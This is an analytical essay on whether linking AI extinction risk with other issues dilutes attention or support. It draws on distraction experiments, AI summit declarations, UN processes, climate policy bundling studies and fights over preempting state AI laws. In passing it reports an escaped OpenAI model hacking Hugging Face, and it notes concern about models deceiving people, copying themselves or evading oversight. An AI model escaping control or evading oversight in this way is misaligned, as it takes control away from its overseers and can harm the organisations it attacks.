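Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. They recruited all participants through Prolific, in samples balanced for gender and ideology.

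The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

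The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines, in points on the rating scale, compared with no headlines.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

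Testing many outcomes tends to produce some apparent effects by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Both effects on existential harm and the +0.18 effect on immediate harm remained significant after the correction. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance (P = 0.051).

That fall deserves some weight because it is larger than most of the other effects and in the direction the critics predicted. Study 3, an attempt to reproduce it with a larger sample, found a small rise instead. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that this result is compatible with anything from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but a large one is hard to reconcile with Study 3.

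The experiments are better evidence about worry than about attention, because a participant can rate every danger highly, while a reader with ten minutes for the news has to skip some stories. The participants also answered right after reading a few headlines, so the results are weak evidence of the effects of years of coverage.

The published results also don't settle whether present harms distract from extinction risk. A commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomed the findings, pointed out that one can't assume the effect is the same in reverse. The reverse effect is the one that matters for campaigners who want to link extinction risk to a more familiar problem.

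### Coalitions, money and news coverage

The same post quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once made the distraction argument and now says he was wrong. He separates the claim about individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from the claim about the coalitions that influence policy, and thinks the evidence has supported neither. His example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which benefited both campaigners on extinction and campaigners on present harms, even though the two groups were generally unwilling to work together. The order covered biological weapons and dangerous models as well as discrimination, privacy and workers' rights.

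Funding for other AI concerns did not obviously disappear either. In November 2023, after public interest in extinction had peaked that spring, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest, including protecting democracy and workers. They might have given more if extinction had not been in the news, but the coverage did not stop them from giving.

News coverage also leans towards present harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists focus more than researchers do on tangible effects on society, such as economic and environmental damage and misinformation. This doesn't show what journalists would have covered otherwise. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding,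 expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites researchers who believe that influential plans for governing AI have made well-documented harms less visible.

### When two threats share a story

This evidence has limited bearing on linking. COVID-19 was a separate threat that competed with climate change, and the AI experiments showed each group headlines about only one kind of risk. Linking presents two threats as parts of one problem, so attention to one may also count as attention to the other.

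Suppose newspapers run two stories a week about AI risk and eight about nuclear weapons, and a joint campaign replaces them with nine stories about both. If AI takes up a third of each story, its coverage rises from two stories to the equivalent of three, while nuclear coverage falls from eight to six. AI gains coverage if it gets more than 22% of the joint total, but nuclear weapons need more than 89%. Disarmament campaigners therefore have more reason to fear dilution than AI campaigners do.

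The calculation changes if one story can be about both threats. An article about whether software should advise a president during a missile alert is about AI and nuclear weapons throughout. Nine such articles would give both subjects more coverage than they had before. An article that only lists the two dangers is more likely to divide its space between them.

The pandemic offers some evidence that connected issues share attention. Sisco and colleagues found that as COVID-19 took over Twitter and the news, attention to climate change and terrorism fell there, while attention to the economy and unemployment rose. Lockdowns had closed businesses and put people out of work. But people would have talked about the economic damage even if no campaigner had connected it to the pandemic. If AI works the same way, a nuclear crisis would draw attention to AI in missile warning and away from AI risks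 unrelated to the crisis.

A joint message can also draw attention to its weakest part. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that critics who see a list of dangers often attack the one they find least plausible and ignore the rest. The people who answered the extinction statement by saying that climate change mattered more did something similar.

### Tying climate to COVID recovery

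Bergquist, De Roche and colleagues (2022), in *The politics of intersecting crises*, tested deliberate links between the pandemic and climate change in the United States and Canada. They ran one experiment four times. Some participants read about COVID-19 alone, while others read that the virus and climate change were alike because both grow exponentially and call for early action. The individual results were inconsistent, but overall the comparison raised worry about climate change by a tiny amount, 0.085 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had read the comparison would be more worried than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 52% of the time.

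Even this small effect may not come from the link. The comparison group read nothing about the climate, so any reminder of climate change might have had the same effect. To find out whether linking helps, the study would have needed a group that read only about climate change.

In another of their experiments, 1,695 Americans and 1,058 Canadians chose between economic recovery packages with randomly varied contents. The researchers used participants' ratings to estimate support for a cheap package without climate measures and an expensive one that invested in clean energy and made companies cut pollution in return for aid. In the United States, estimated support was 66 points out of 100 for the cheap package and 78 for the expensive one, even though the expensive one cost $3 trillion rather than $500 billion. In Canada, the estimates were 61 and 75.

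Linking packages to environmental measures made Republicans more likely to choose them. Requiring companies to cut pollution raised the likelihood by 11 percentage points and investing in clean energy raised it by 9, compared with 13 and 12 points among Democrats. Some of this may reflect support for public investment of any kind, since Republicans also preferred packages that invested in fossil fuels to packages with no infrastructure spending.

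The packages had no party labels, and participants heard no opponent call the climate measures a distraction from the pandemic. Participants also saw every measure listed, so the experiment shows that people will accept action on two threats together, but not that they would notice both in ordinary news coverage.

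## What happened when AI summits widened their agenda

Between 2023 and 2026, governments held four international summits on AI. The first focused on the dangers of the most capable models, and later hosts added jobs, energy, economic development and access to technology. If a longer agenda dilutes attention to catastrophic risk, that should show in what these governments signed. The summits are only a partial guide to the effects of linking AI with nuclear war or pandemics, because most of the added topics were ordinary policy aims rather than other catastrophes.

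### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The table compares the text that most countries signed at each summit. The European Union signed all four. The last column is a rough word count of the passages on safety, security or severe risk, excluding the lists of countries.

| Summit | Main theme | Countries | US signed | China signed | Text on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks from the most capable AI | 28 | Yes | Yes | About 45% |
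| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 27 | Yes | No | About 50% |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI in the public interest | 58 | No | Yes | About 9% |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI for development | 87 | Yes | Yes | About 12% |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI and expressed particular concern about biotechnology and cybersecurity. The attending countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies based on it. The declaration also welcomed AI's uses in health, education, food security and climate policy, so even this summit covered more than risk. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that a smaller group of ten countries and the EU went further and discussed testing with AI companies.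 This group did not include China.

The hosts of the Seoul summit gave innovation and inclusivity the same weight as safety, yet the ministers there produced the most specific text on severe risks in the series. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes their statement, in which six of the 13 thematic paragraphs concern safety. The ministers said a model could be severely dangerous if it could meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

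Participants from more than 100 countries came to Paris. In the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the paragraph on trust and safety has three sentences. The signatories praised the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised more work on transparency and the integrity of information. They did not mention thresholds, weapons or loss of control. They reported more progress on other subjects, including a new platform for public-interest AI and an observatory on AI's energy use. Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that discussions of AI risks were "sidelined".

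*India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) described the fourth summit as the first in the Global South. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) has seven themes, including "Secure and Trusted AI", but does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". In it, countries recognized the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and took note of several voluntary platforms and guides. *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (The Week, 2026) credited India with having "widened the lens" from frontier risks to development.

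Between the Seoul and Paris summits, governments cut the text on safety in their statement from more than 800 words to about 70. Adding topics alone would have diluted the safety passages without shortening them. The Paris statement is about half as long as the Seoul one, so there was room to repeat the Seoul language on weapons and human oversight, but the governments left it out.

### What governments and companies kept

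The early summits produced some lasting work. A scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, commissioned by governments, appeared in an interim version for Seoul and in full for Paris. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, which joined those of other countries in a network.

The plan for thresholds fared worse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described defining thresholds as a key next step for the summit series, but governments announced none in the Paris statement.

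Companies made the firmest promises. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), 16 of them agreed at Seoul to publish frameworks defining what level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes some work by two of the eight: IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

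Publishing a vague safety framework doesn't commit a company to much. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve published frameworks and found it hard to tell from them whether companies had kept their commitments. The median score was about 18%, and a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally if they approach a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but it cites the companies' own documents, and an outside panel did the grading.

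Competition between companies explains much of that retreat, regardless of the Paris agenda, but a summit still gives companies a deadline. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) argued that regular meetings had been essential for turning discussion into firm commitments. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, so the deadline set in Seoul worked even though Paris was mostly about other things. Governments set no new deadline on severe risks in Paris. When companies later published fuller frameworks, legal deadlines in the United States and the EU were approaching.

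The promises made at the later summits are harder to assess because they require so little of governments. A government that took note of a voluntary platform, for example, has kept its word even if it never uses the platform.

### Did the wider agenda push safety out?

Velasco and colleagues, writing just before the Paris summit, expected a wider agenda to cause trouble. They attributed the ozone treaty's success partly to its clear scope. They thought adding the benefits of advanced AI would attract more participants, but adding general technology issues such as misinformation could draw the summits into disputes like those over social media. They proposed two tracks, one for the leading AI countries on governing advanced AI and one for a broader group on AI in the public interest.

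The order of events partly supports the concern that a wider agenda leaves less room for safety. France had already divided its summit into five workstreams before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, so Washington's loss of interest in safety did not cause the wider agenda. That agenda explains why safety got less of the summit. It does not explain why the governments said almost nothing specific about safety, because one of the five workstreams was on trust, safety and security.

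The rival explanation is that safety lost ground because governments changed, and that the wider agenda kept countries involved that would have ignored a meeting about frontier models. Trump had replaced Biden three weeks before Paris, and his vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States did not sign the summit's text. Britain, which also had a new government, refused to sign too, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A stronger safety section might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it would probably have made the United States even less likely to do so.

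The lists of countries offer some support for the claim about participation. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley Park, 22 signed in Paris, along with 36 that had not been at the first summit. In New Delhi, 26 of the original 28 signed, and so did Russia, Iran and Cuba. But much of what the additional countries endorsed was uncontroversial, as the theory of adding parties to a negotiation would predict, since it is easier to get 87 countries to sign a text that doesn't require them to do anything.

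Some countries without a leading AI company took part without needing a development agenda. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia all joined the Bletchley declaration. This is weak evidence about other countries, because Britain chose whom to invite, and nobody knows which governments would have turned down a larger meeting on safety alone.

China's choices fit neither explanation well. It joined the Bletchley declaration, the text most focused on frontier risk, but did not sign at Seoul, where the agenda was already wider. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China then signed in Paris. The Seoul leaders' declaration called for protecting "democratic values", which may have put China off more than anything about safety. However, China also stayed out of the Seoul ministers' statement, which doesn't contain the phrase.

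### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Successive drafts of the Paris statement would be the best evidence of why it omitted the Seoul thresholds. If an early draft contained the thresholds and the new American administration had them removed, the change of government would be the cause. If they were missing from the start, France's choice of agenda would be the more likely cause. A record of refused invitations would also help show which countries stay away from a narrow meeting.

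A more direct test would be for governments to hold a separate safety meeting at a broad summit, as in the two-track proposal, with its own officials and statement. If other topics had been crowding out safety, this meeting should produce specific commitments even from governments with little enthusiasm for the subject. Its statement would be as vague as the main one if the governments' lack of enthusiasm was the problem.

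The network of AI safety institutes has a narrow technical remit and never took on jobs or development, yet in late 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Because its agenda was never crowded, changes of government are a better explanation for the change. The new name doesn't mean that members stopped testing models for dangerous abilities, so it is better evidence of what governments were willing to say than of what they did.

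Events in late 2026 suggest a third explanation, that governments take more interest in severe risk after incidents. On November 9, France signed the Paris call for AI safety and security with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. Between February 2025 and November 2026, an escaped OpenAI model hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Emmanuel Macron was president of France at both times, so a change of leader does not explain why France's emphasis shifted.

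The Paris call also shows how much support a narrow text can lose. Six countries backed it at its launch, compared with 58 for the broad statement issued in the same city 21 months earlier. More may join because the call remains open for signature, but neither the United States nor China had signed on the first day.

### AI on the United Nations agenda

The UN has always discussed AI alongside other issues. Governments agreed the Global Digital Compact at a September 2024 summit on the future of international cooperation. Most of the compact concerns internet access, data and human rights online, but it also committed them to creating a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025.

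| Process | What governments have decided | What they have only discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact | To start a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI; the compact is not binding | Limits on the most capable models |
| Scientific panel on AI | To have 40 experts assess the evidence in regular reports | What to do about the panel's findings |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | To hold regular meetings, with the first two planned for Geneva and New York | Common rules and standards |
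| Security Council meeting, September 2026 | To hear from AI company leaders | Common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents |

These decisions create places to study and discuss AI, but none of them restricts what a company or government may build. That doesn't prove a crowded agenda held the UN back. The Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command dealt with a single subject and made more specific demands, yet it lost the support of every nuclear-armed state.

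AI got plenty of attention at the General Assembly in September 2026, despite a crowded agenda. Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres named "three existential threats" beforehand: runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, reports that Guterres's final address to the Assembly also covered wars and UN reform. Yet Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, writes that AI "took center stage" that week. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute and has an interest in saying so, but he had evidence for it. The scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Macron and Finland's president, Alexander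 Stubb, pressed for stronger controls. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

The UN therefore had attention, though the Hugging Face incident had probably done more to attract it than any choice about the agenda. The governments that mattered most still disagreed about what to do.

Finland and Norway instead gathered supporters for a text of their own. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on September 21 with signatures from leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The call is a statement by willing governments, not a UN decision, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories.

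The call deals almost entirely with safety, but Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Moldova signed it. One reason may be that it includes a little of what developing countries wanted from Paris and New Delhi. It promises not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, and asks that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. These clauses take up only a few lines, and they serve the call's main purpose, because a government that can't evaluate a model can't do much to enforce rules about it. This is closer to substantive linkage than the long list of subjects in the Paris statement, and nobody had to drop the safety demands to achieve it.

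Those demands are still modest. The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. On international control, they ask UN members only to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. They do not define those thresholds, which the ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by February 2025.

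## Whether policy packages gain or lose supporters

Governments risked little by signing the long texts of the AI summits because the texts were not binding. Backing a policy package, such as a bill on several issues, is riskier because all of its measures take effect if it passes.

Adding a measure to an AI rule increases support only if it attracts more people than it drives away. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of an electorate is liberal and half conservative, and that 70% of each half supports mandatory testing of AI models. Campaigners then add a climate measure. Liberal support rises to 75% and conservative support falls to 50%. Total support drops from 70% to 62.5%, and the two groups, which had supported testing equally, are now 25 points apart. To get back to 70% overall without regaining conservatives, the campaigners would need the support of 90% of liberals.

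Adding a climate measure could help a rule that was already divisive. If 70% of liberals and only 20% of conservatives supported testing, the total would be 45%. If the climate measure moved those figures to 85% and 10%, the total would rise to 47.5%, because the rule had few conservative supporters to lose. A rule with support on both sides has more to lose from the addition of a divisive measure. The 2026 focus groups in which liberals and conservatives backed the same six AI measures suggest that AI rules are closer to this second case.

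A package's chances also depend on where the decision is made. Support of 62.5% would comfortably win a referendum, but most bills in the US Senate need 60 of the 100 votes. One party rarely has that many, so a package that nearly all of one party's senators oppose will usually fail.

### Two climate experiments

No published experiment appears to have tested packages that combine AI rules with action on another global threat. The best evidence comes from two large experiments on American climate policy, whose conclusions seem to conflict.

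*Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) found that packages gain supporters. It estimated the effects of 40 policies using two conjoint experiments on a representative sample of 2,476 Americans. In a conjoint experiment, researchers assemble packages at random from a menu and ask people to choose between them. *Voter Attitudes, Policy Preferences, and Climate Change* (Bergquist, 2019) presented state legislators with packages that varied in their carbon tax, social policy, economic policy, program size, monthly cost and whether the sponsors were Democrats or a bipartisan group.

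Because each package combines features at random, packages with a job guarantee are otherwise similar, on average, to those without one. If people choose 56% of the packages with a job guarantee and 44% of those with no economic policy, the guarantee raises the share chosen by 12 percentage points.

Adding economic measures such as a job guarantee, unionized clean energy jobs or retraining for fossil fuel workers raised support by an average of 12 points, according to the researchers' account in Good Authority's *Protesters want justice*. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* reports gains of 6 to 14 points for individual economic measures, none of which reduced Republican support. Social measures added 11 points on average. Some, such as affordable housing and a $15 minimum wage, were popular, but government-run health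 insurance and free college reduced Republican support even though they raised support overall. Bergquist told the legislators in a slide that not all bundles are winners.

Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, used a simpler paired design. They randomly assigned 2,521 American adults, half liberal and half conservative, to five groups. One group rated four climate policies alone: a carbon tax, research funding, tax incentives for renewable energy and a clean electricity requirement. Each of the other groups rated the same policies with one kind of measure attached. Ratings ran from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support).

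| Addition to the climate policy | Change in support, all participants | Liberals' average | Conservatives' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Social justice | −0.05 | 0.725 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Roads, bridges and rail | −0.01 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| A pause on new environmental regulations | −0.08 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

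The changes in the second column are adjusted for age, income and other differences between the groups. The averages for liberals and conservatives exclude people who described themselves as only "somewhat" liberal or conservative.

No addition raised support, and two lowered it by more than chance would explain. The pause on regulations shows the risk of trying to win over the other side by adding something it wants. With the pause attached, liberals liked the climate policies much less, people who were somewhat conservative liked them less, and committed conservatives liked them hardly any more. The gap between the two sides halved only because liberals' support fell.

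The social justice measures, one of which reserved a quarter of new infrastructure contracts for businesses owned by women or minorities, lost conservative supporters without gaining liberal ones. In UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations*, Leaf Van Boven, one of the researchers, explained both results by saying that people oppose what they dislike more strongly than they support what they like. The figures fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because the researchers didn't ask participants what they thought of each added measure by itself.

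### Why the experiments disagree

The two studies conflict less than their titles imply. Both found that some additions drive conservatives or Republicans away but that economic help does not. They differ on whether economic help attracts new supporters. Marshall and colleagues saw a pattern like the earlier one, with a small gain among liberals, but couldn't distinguish it from chance. Their margin of error was about ±0.04, so a modest gain remains possible.

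The two studies also measured different things. The 12 points in the conjoint study are a change in how often people preferred a package to a rival package. Someone who opposes all climate policy may still prefer the version that retrains coal miners, and would count toward the 12 points without supporting it. In the paired design, that person could answer "strongly oppose" both times. A vote on a bill is usually a choice between the bill and no bill, so the paired design is the better guide to whether a package would gain votes. The conjoint design is better for comparing many possible additions and finding the least harmful.

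The packages also differed in content, as Bergquist and colleagues tested many popular economic and social programs, while Marshall and colleagues deliberately included measures that appeal to only one side. Matt Burgess, another of the 2024 researchers, told UC Santa Barbara that the average American is economically liberal and socially conservative, which would explain why redistribution did better than social justice. *What kind of energy transition*, a conjoint experiment in several European countries in December 2022, also found that social measures raised support for investment in renewable energy.

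People's views on combining issues seem to depend on which issue comes first. In Bergquist's presentation, 68% of Americans wanted climate policy to be part of a broader program on matters such as jobs and healthcare, and only 18% wanted climate policy alone. Clean energy investment also made pandemic relief packages more popular. Yet when the same three researchers put the question directly to about 1,000 Americans in May 2020, 58% said Congress should focus on relief alone, according to Equitable Growth's *Americans want green spending in federal coronavirus recession relief packages*. Perhaps people put economic help first in both cases, so they liked adding it to climate policy but did not want climate policy to compete with it. If AI resembles climate in this respect, voters would welcome retraining for displaced workers in an AI safety bill more readily than AI safety rules in a jobs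 bill.

Neither study started from an issue with equal support on both sides. In the paired experiment, liberals were much more supportive than conservatives before anything was added. An AI testing rule that both groups supported would have more conservative support to lose, so the losses could be larger than those in the table, though nobody has shown this. Adding something like pandemic preparedness might also affect support quite differently from adding climate policy.

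### The Green New Deal

Participants in these experiments saw a list of measures but no attacks on it from opponents. The Green New Deal is the best-known case of what can happen when opponents attack a climate package. In February 2019 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Edward Markey introduced a resolution that combined clean energy and public transport with well-paid jobs, collective bargaining and funding for higher education.

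*The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (Gustafson et al., 2019) reports surveys of registered voters from December 2018 and April 2019. In the first, when few people had heard of the plan, 81% supported it, including 92% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans. By the second, 59% had heard of it, and Republican support had fallen by 25 percentage points, according to Courthouse News (2019). Conservative Republicans were more than twice as likely as liberal Democrats to say they knew "a lot" about the plan. They may have learned much of what they knew from Fox News, which covered the plan more than CNN and MSNBC combined in the period before a Senate vote, and where commentators claimed that it would eliminate airplanes and steak.

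The researchers linked the decline to conservative media and growing familiarity. But they interviewed different people in each survey, and people who already disliked the plan may have sought out criticism of it. McConnell (2022), in *'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue*, tested the effect of the name. She asked 1,203 residents of the rural western United States about a policy to cut greenhouse gases, create millions of jobs and invest in infrastructure. Some read only that description, while others also read that the policy was the Green New Deal.

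The name lowered average support by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.93 points among Republicans. The drop among Democrats was small enough that it could be due to chance. Telling people about local wildfires, heat waves and water shortages did not reliably restore support. Fewer than 1% of the people invited took part, so the sample may be unrepresentative, but the comparison between its randomly assigned groups is still valid.

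In the invented example at the start of this section, voters withdrew their support because they disliked the climate measure, but McConnell found that participants disliked a set of measures more once they knew its name. A campaign that adds an AI rule to a famous package may therefore lose supporters who would accept every part of it, which is one way partisan sorting begins.

Supporters of the Green New Deal can point to other evidence. *Memo*, a poll by Ganz and McElwee for the progressive group Data for Progress, tested 11 of the plan's components with opposing arguments, party labels and costs attached. Eight still had more supporters than opponents among likely voters. *For Democrats, trying to slow climate change is good politics* (Carmack, Dolšak and Prakash, 2022) suggests that co-sponsoring the resolution helped Democrats in the 2020 elections. The resolution may have helped rally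 one party, but it did not advance as legislation. In March 2019, no senator voted to take it up, 57 voted against, and the other 43 voted "present".

### What legislators gain from packages

Legislators keep combining measures even though voters may dislike the result. Marshall and colleagues suggest that they may do so mainly to trade votes with one another, a practice called logrolling, rather than to win over the public. Their example is the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which paired the largest American investment in clean energy with provisions for oil and gas producers. Democrats included the oil and gas provisions partly to get the vote of Joe Manchin, a senator from coal-producing West Virginia. Every Republican senator opposed the act and Democrats held only half the seats, so it could not pass without him.

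Legislators face a different choice when a measure is part of a bill they feel they must pass. A member who votes against the annual defense act because of one clause also votes against soldiers' pay. Sponsors of minor measures therefore have a strong reason to attach them to the act, as supporters of a law on global catastrophic risk did in 2022.

Senators from both parties had introduced the measure as a standalone bill, the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (U.S. Senate, 2022). It would have set up an interagency committee to study the risks. *Senate Report 117-254* describes other requirements in the bill, including a strategy for meeting Americans' basic needs after a catastrophe and a national exercise to test it. The Senate committee handling the bill sent it to the full Senate on December 13, 2022. Ten days later, a version of it became law as part of the defense act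 for fiscal year 2023.

In that version, the U.S. Congress told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of the risks. According to FindLaw, the law required a report to Congress within one year and every ten years after that, and the report had to include experts' estimates of catastrophic and existential risk.

A research center run by the policy institute RAND did the analysis for the two agencies. RAND (2024) covered AI, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It came out in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline for the first report. RAND's newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), reported that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade.

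The assessment has had little visible effect on AI policy. It gave officials a common description of six dangers, but no later AI law appears to be based on it, and the act places no duty on AI companies. Congress could pass the act easily because it required the government to study and plan, which threatened nobody's interests, but that is also why the act achieved so little.

The act also shows a practical drawback of treating unlike threats together. Its ten-year interval between reports is reasonable for supervolcanoes but far too long for AI, which has changed greatly since RAND published its assessment. The next report is not due until the early 2030s.

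### Attempts to override state AI laws

Opponents of AI regulation have used packages too. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have used federal preemption to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterward that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. Because the margin was one vote, her opposition could have defeated the whole bill.

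The Senate considered the bill under a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on the use of artists' voices, agreed to a five-year version with exceptions but then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, then passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50.

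The clause passed the House as part of a package, but almost every senator voted to remove it when the Senate considered it separately. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had clearly lost. Still, the contrast shows how much the package had protected the clause until opponents could force a separate vote.

Republican leaders tried again that November, when they considered adding preemption to the defense act for fiscal year 2026. Trump publicly supported the idea, but they dropped it in early December after members of both parties objected. The catastrophic risk law had passed easily as part of the defense act in 2022, but many members cared about preemption, and including it could have lost the defense act votes it needed. Adding a clause to a must-pass bill can work when few people strongly oppose the clause, because a bitterly contested one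 endangers the whole bill.

Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and directed officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws they considered too burdensome. An order can't repeal a state law, so he also asked his advisers to draft a proposal for Congress.

The White House published that proposal in March 2026, combining preemption with protection for children, help for artists and writers, and measures to keep data centers from raising household electricity bills. The same month, Blackburn released a draft that combined preemption of some state AI laws with new duties for AI developers and rules on children's online safety. Both packages offered opponents something in exchange for their support, whereas the 2025 attempts relied on a bill that members did not want to defeat. Neither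 package had displaced the state laws by December 2026, when California's SB 53 was in force and New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

A future package of this kind could be a hard choice for supporters of AI safety. A federal testing requirement would cover the whole country, but supporters might have to give up state rules that already apply. The polls and experiments on climate packages don't help much with that decision, because the federal requirement and the state rules both concern AI and the same person may value both. Much would depend on whether the federal rule was at least as strict as the state rules it replaced, and on whether states could still act if Congress failed to update it.

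### Measures that serve two goals

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, an adviser to the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, suggests a way to gain new supporters without a policy package. Whittlestone wants campaigners to look for proposals that reduce AI risks and also genuinely serve another goal. For example, using AI to develop vaccines would help protect people from pathogens engineered with AI, and could appeal to a government that wants economic growth. Another example is a government team that monitors AI capabilities, since its knowledge is also useful for industrial policy and national security.

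A single measure with two justifications avoids the difficulty that Marshall and colleagues found. Liberals in their experiment could support the carbon tax and still object to the pause on regulations, because these were separate measures. With a vaccine program, someone who thinks AI risk is exaggerated can support it for the sake of public health without having to accept another provision. SB 53's weapons clause works the same way.

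If a measure really serves both goals, officials who cared only about the non-AI goal should still want it at that price. A vaccine program would probably pass this test. A requirement to test models for signs that they could escape human control would probably fail it if campaigners presented the requirement to a finance ministry as a way to raise growth. Officials who discovered this might trust the next proposal less. Whittlestone warns against such "false pretenses".

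The approach also leaves out some of the policies that matter most to people worried about loss of control. A limit on training powerful models costs companies money and has few benefits for anyone who doesn't share the worry, so its supporters have to persuade people of the risk from AI itself or offer them something in return for their support. Even a measure with two purposes can end up mainly serving the more popular one. For example, a government monitoring team set up partly to promote innovation may spend most of its time tracking business opportunities unless its mandate also requires it to test for dangerous abilities.

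Crisis preparedness, Whittlestone's remaining example, may be the least vulnerable to this. A government preparing for a cyberattack on its power grid needs backup systems, a way to share warnings, and officials who know who is in charge. It needs all of these whether the attacker is a criminal using AI or an AI system that has escaped its developer.

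## How a risk becomes a party issue, and where AI stands

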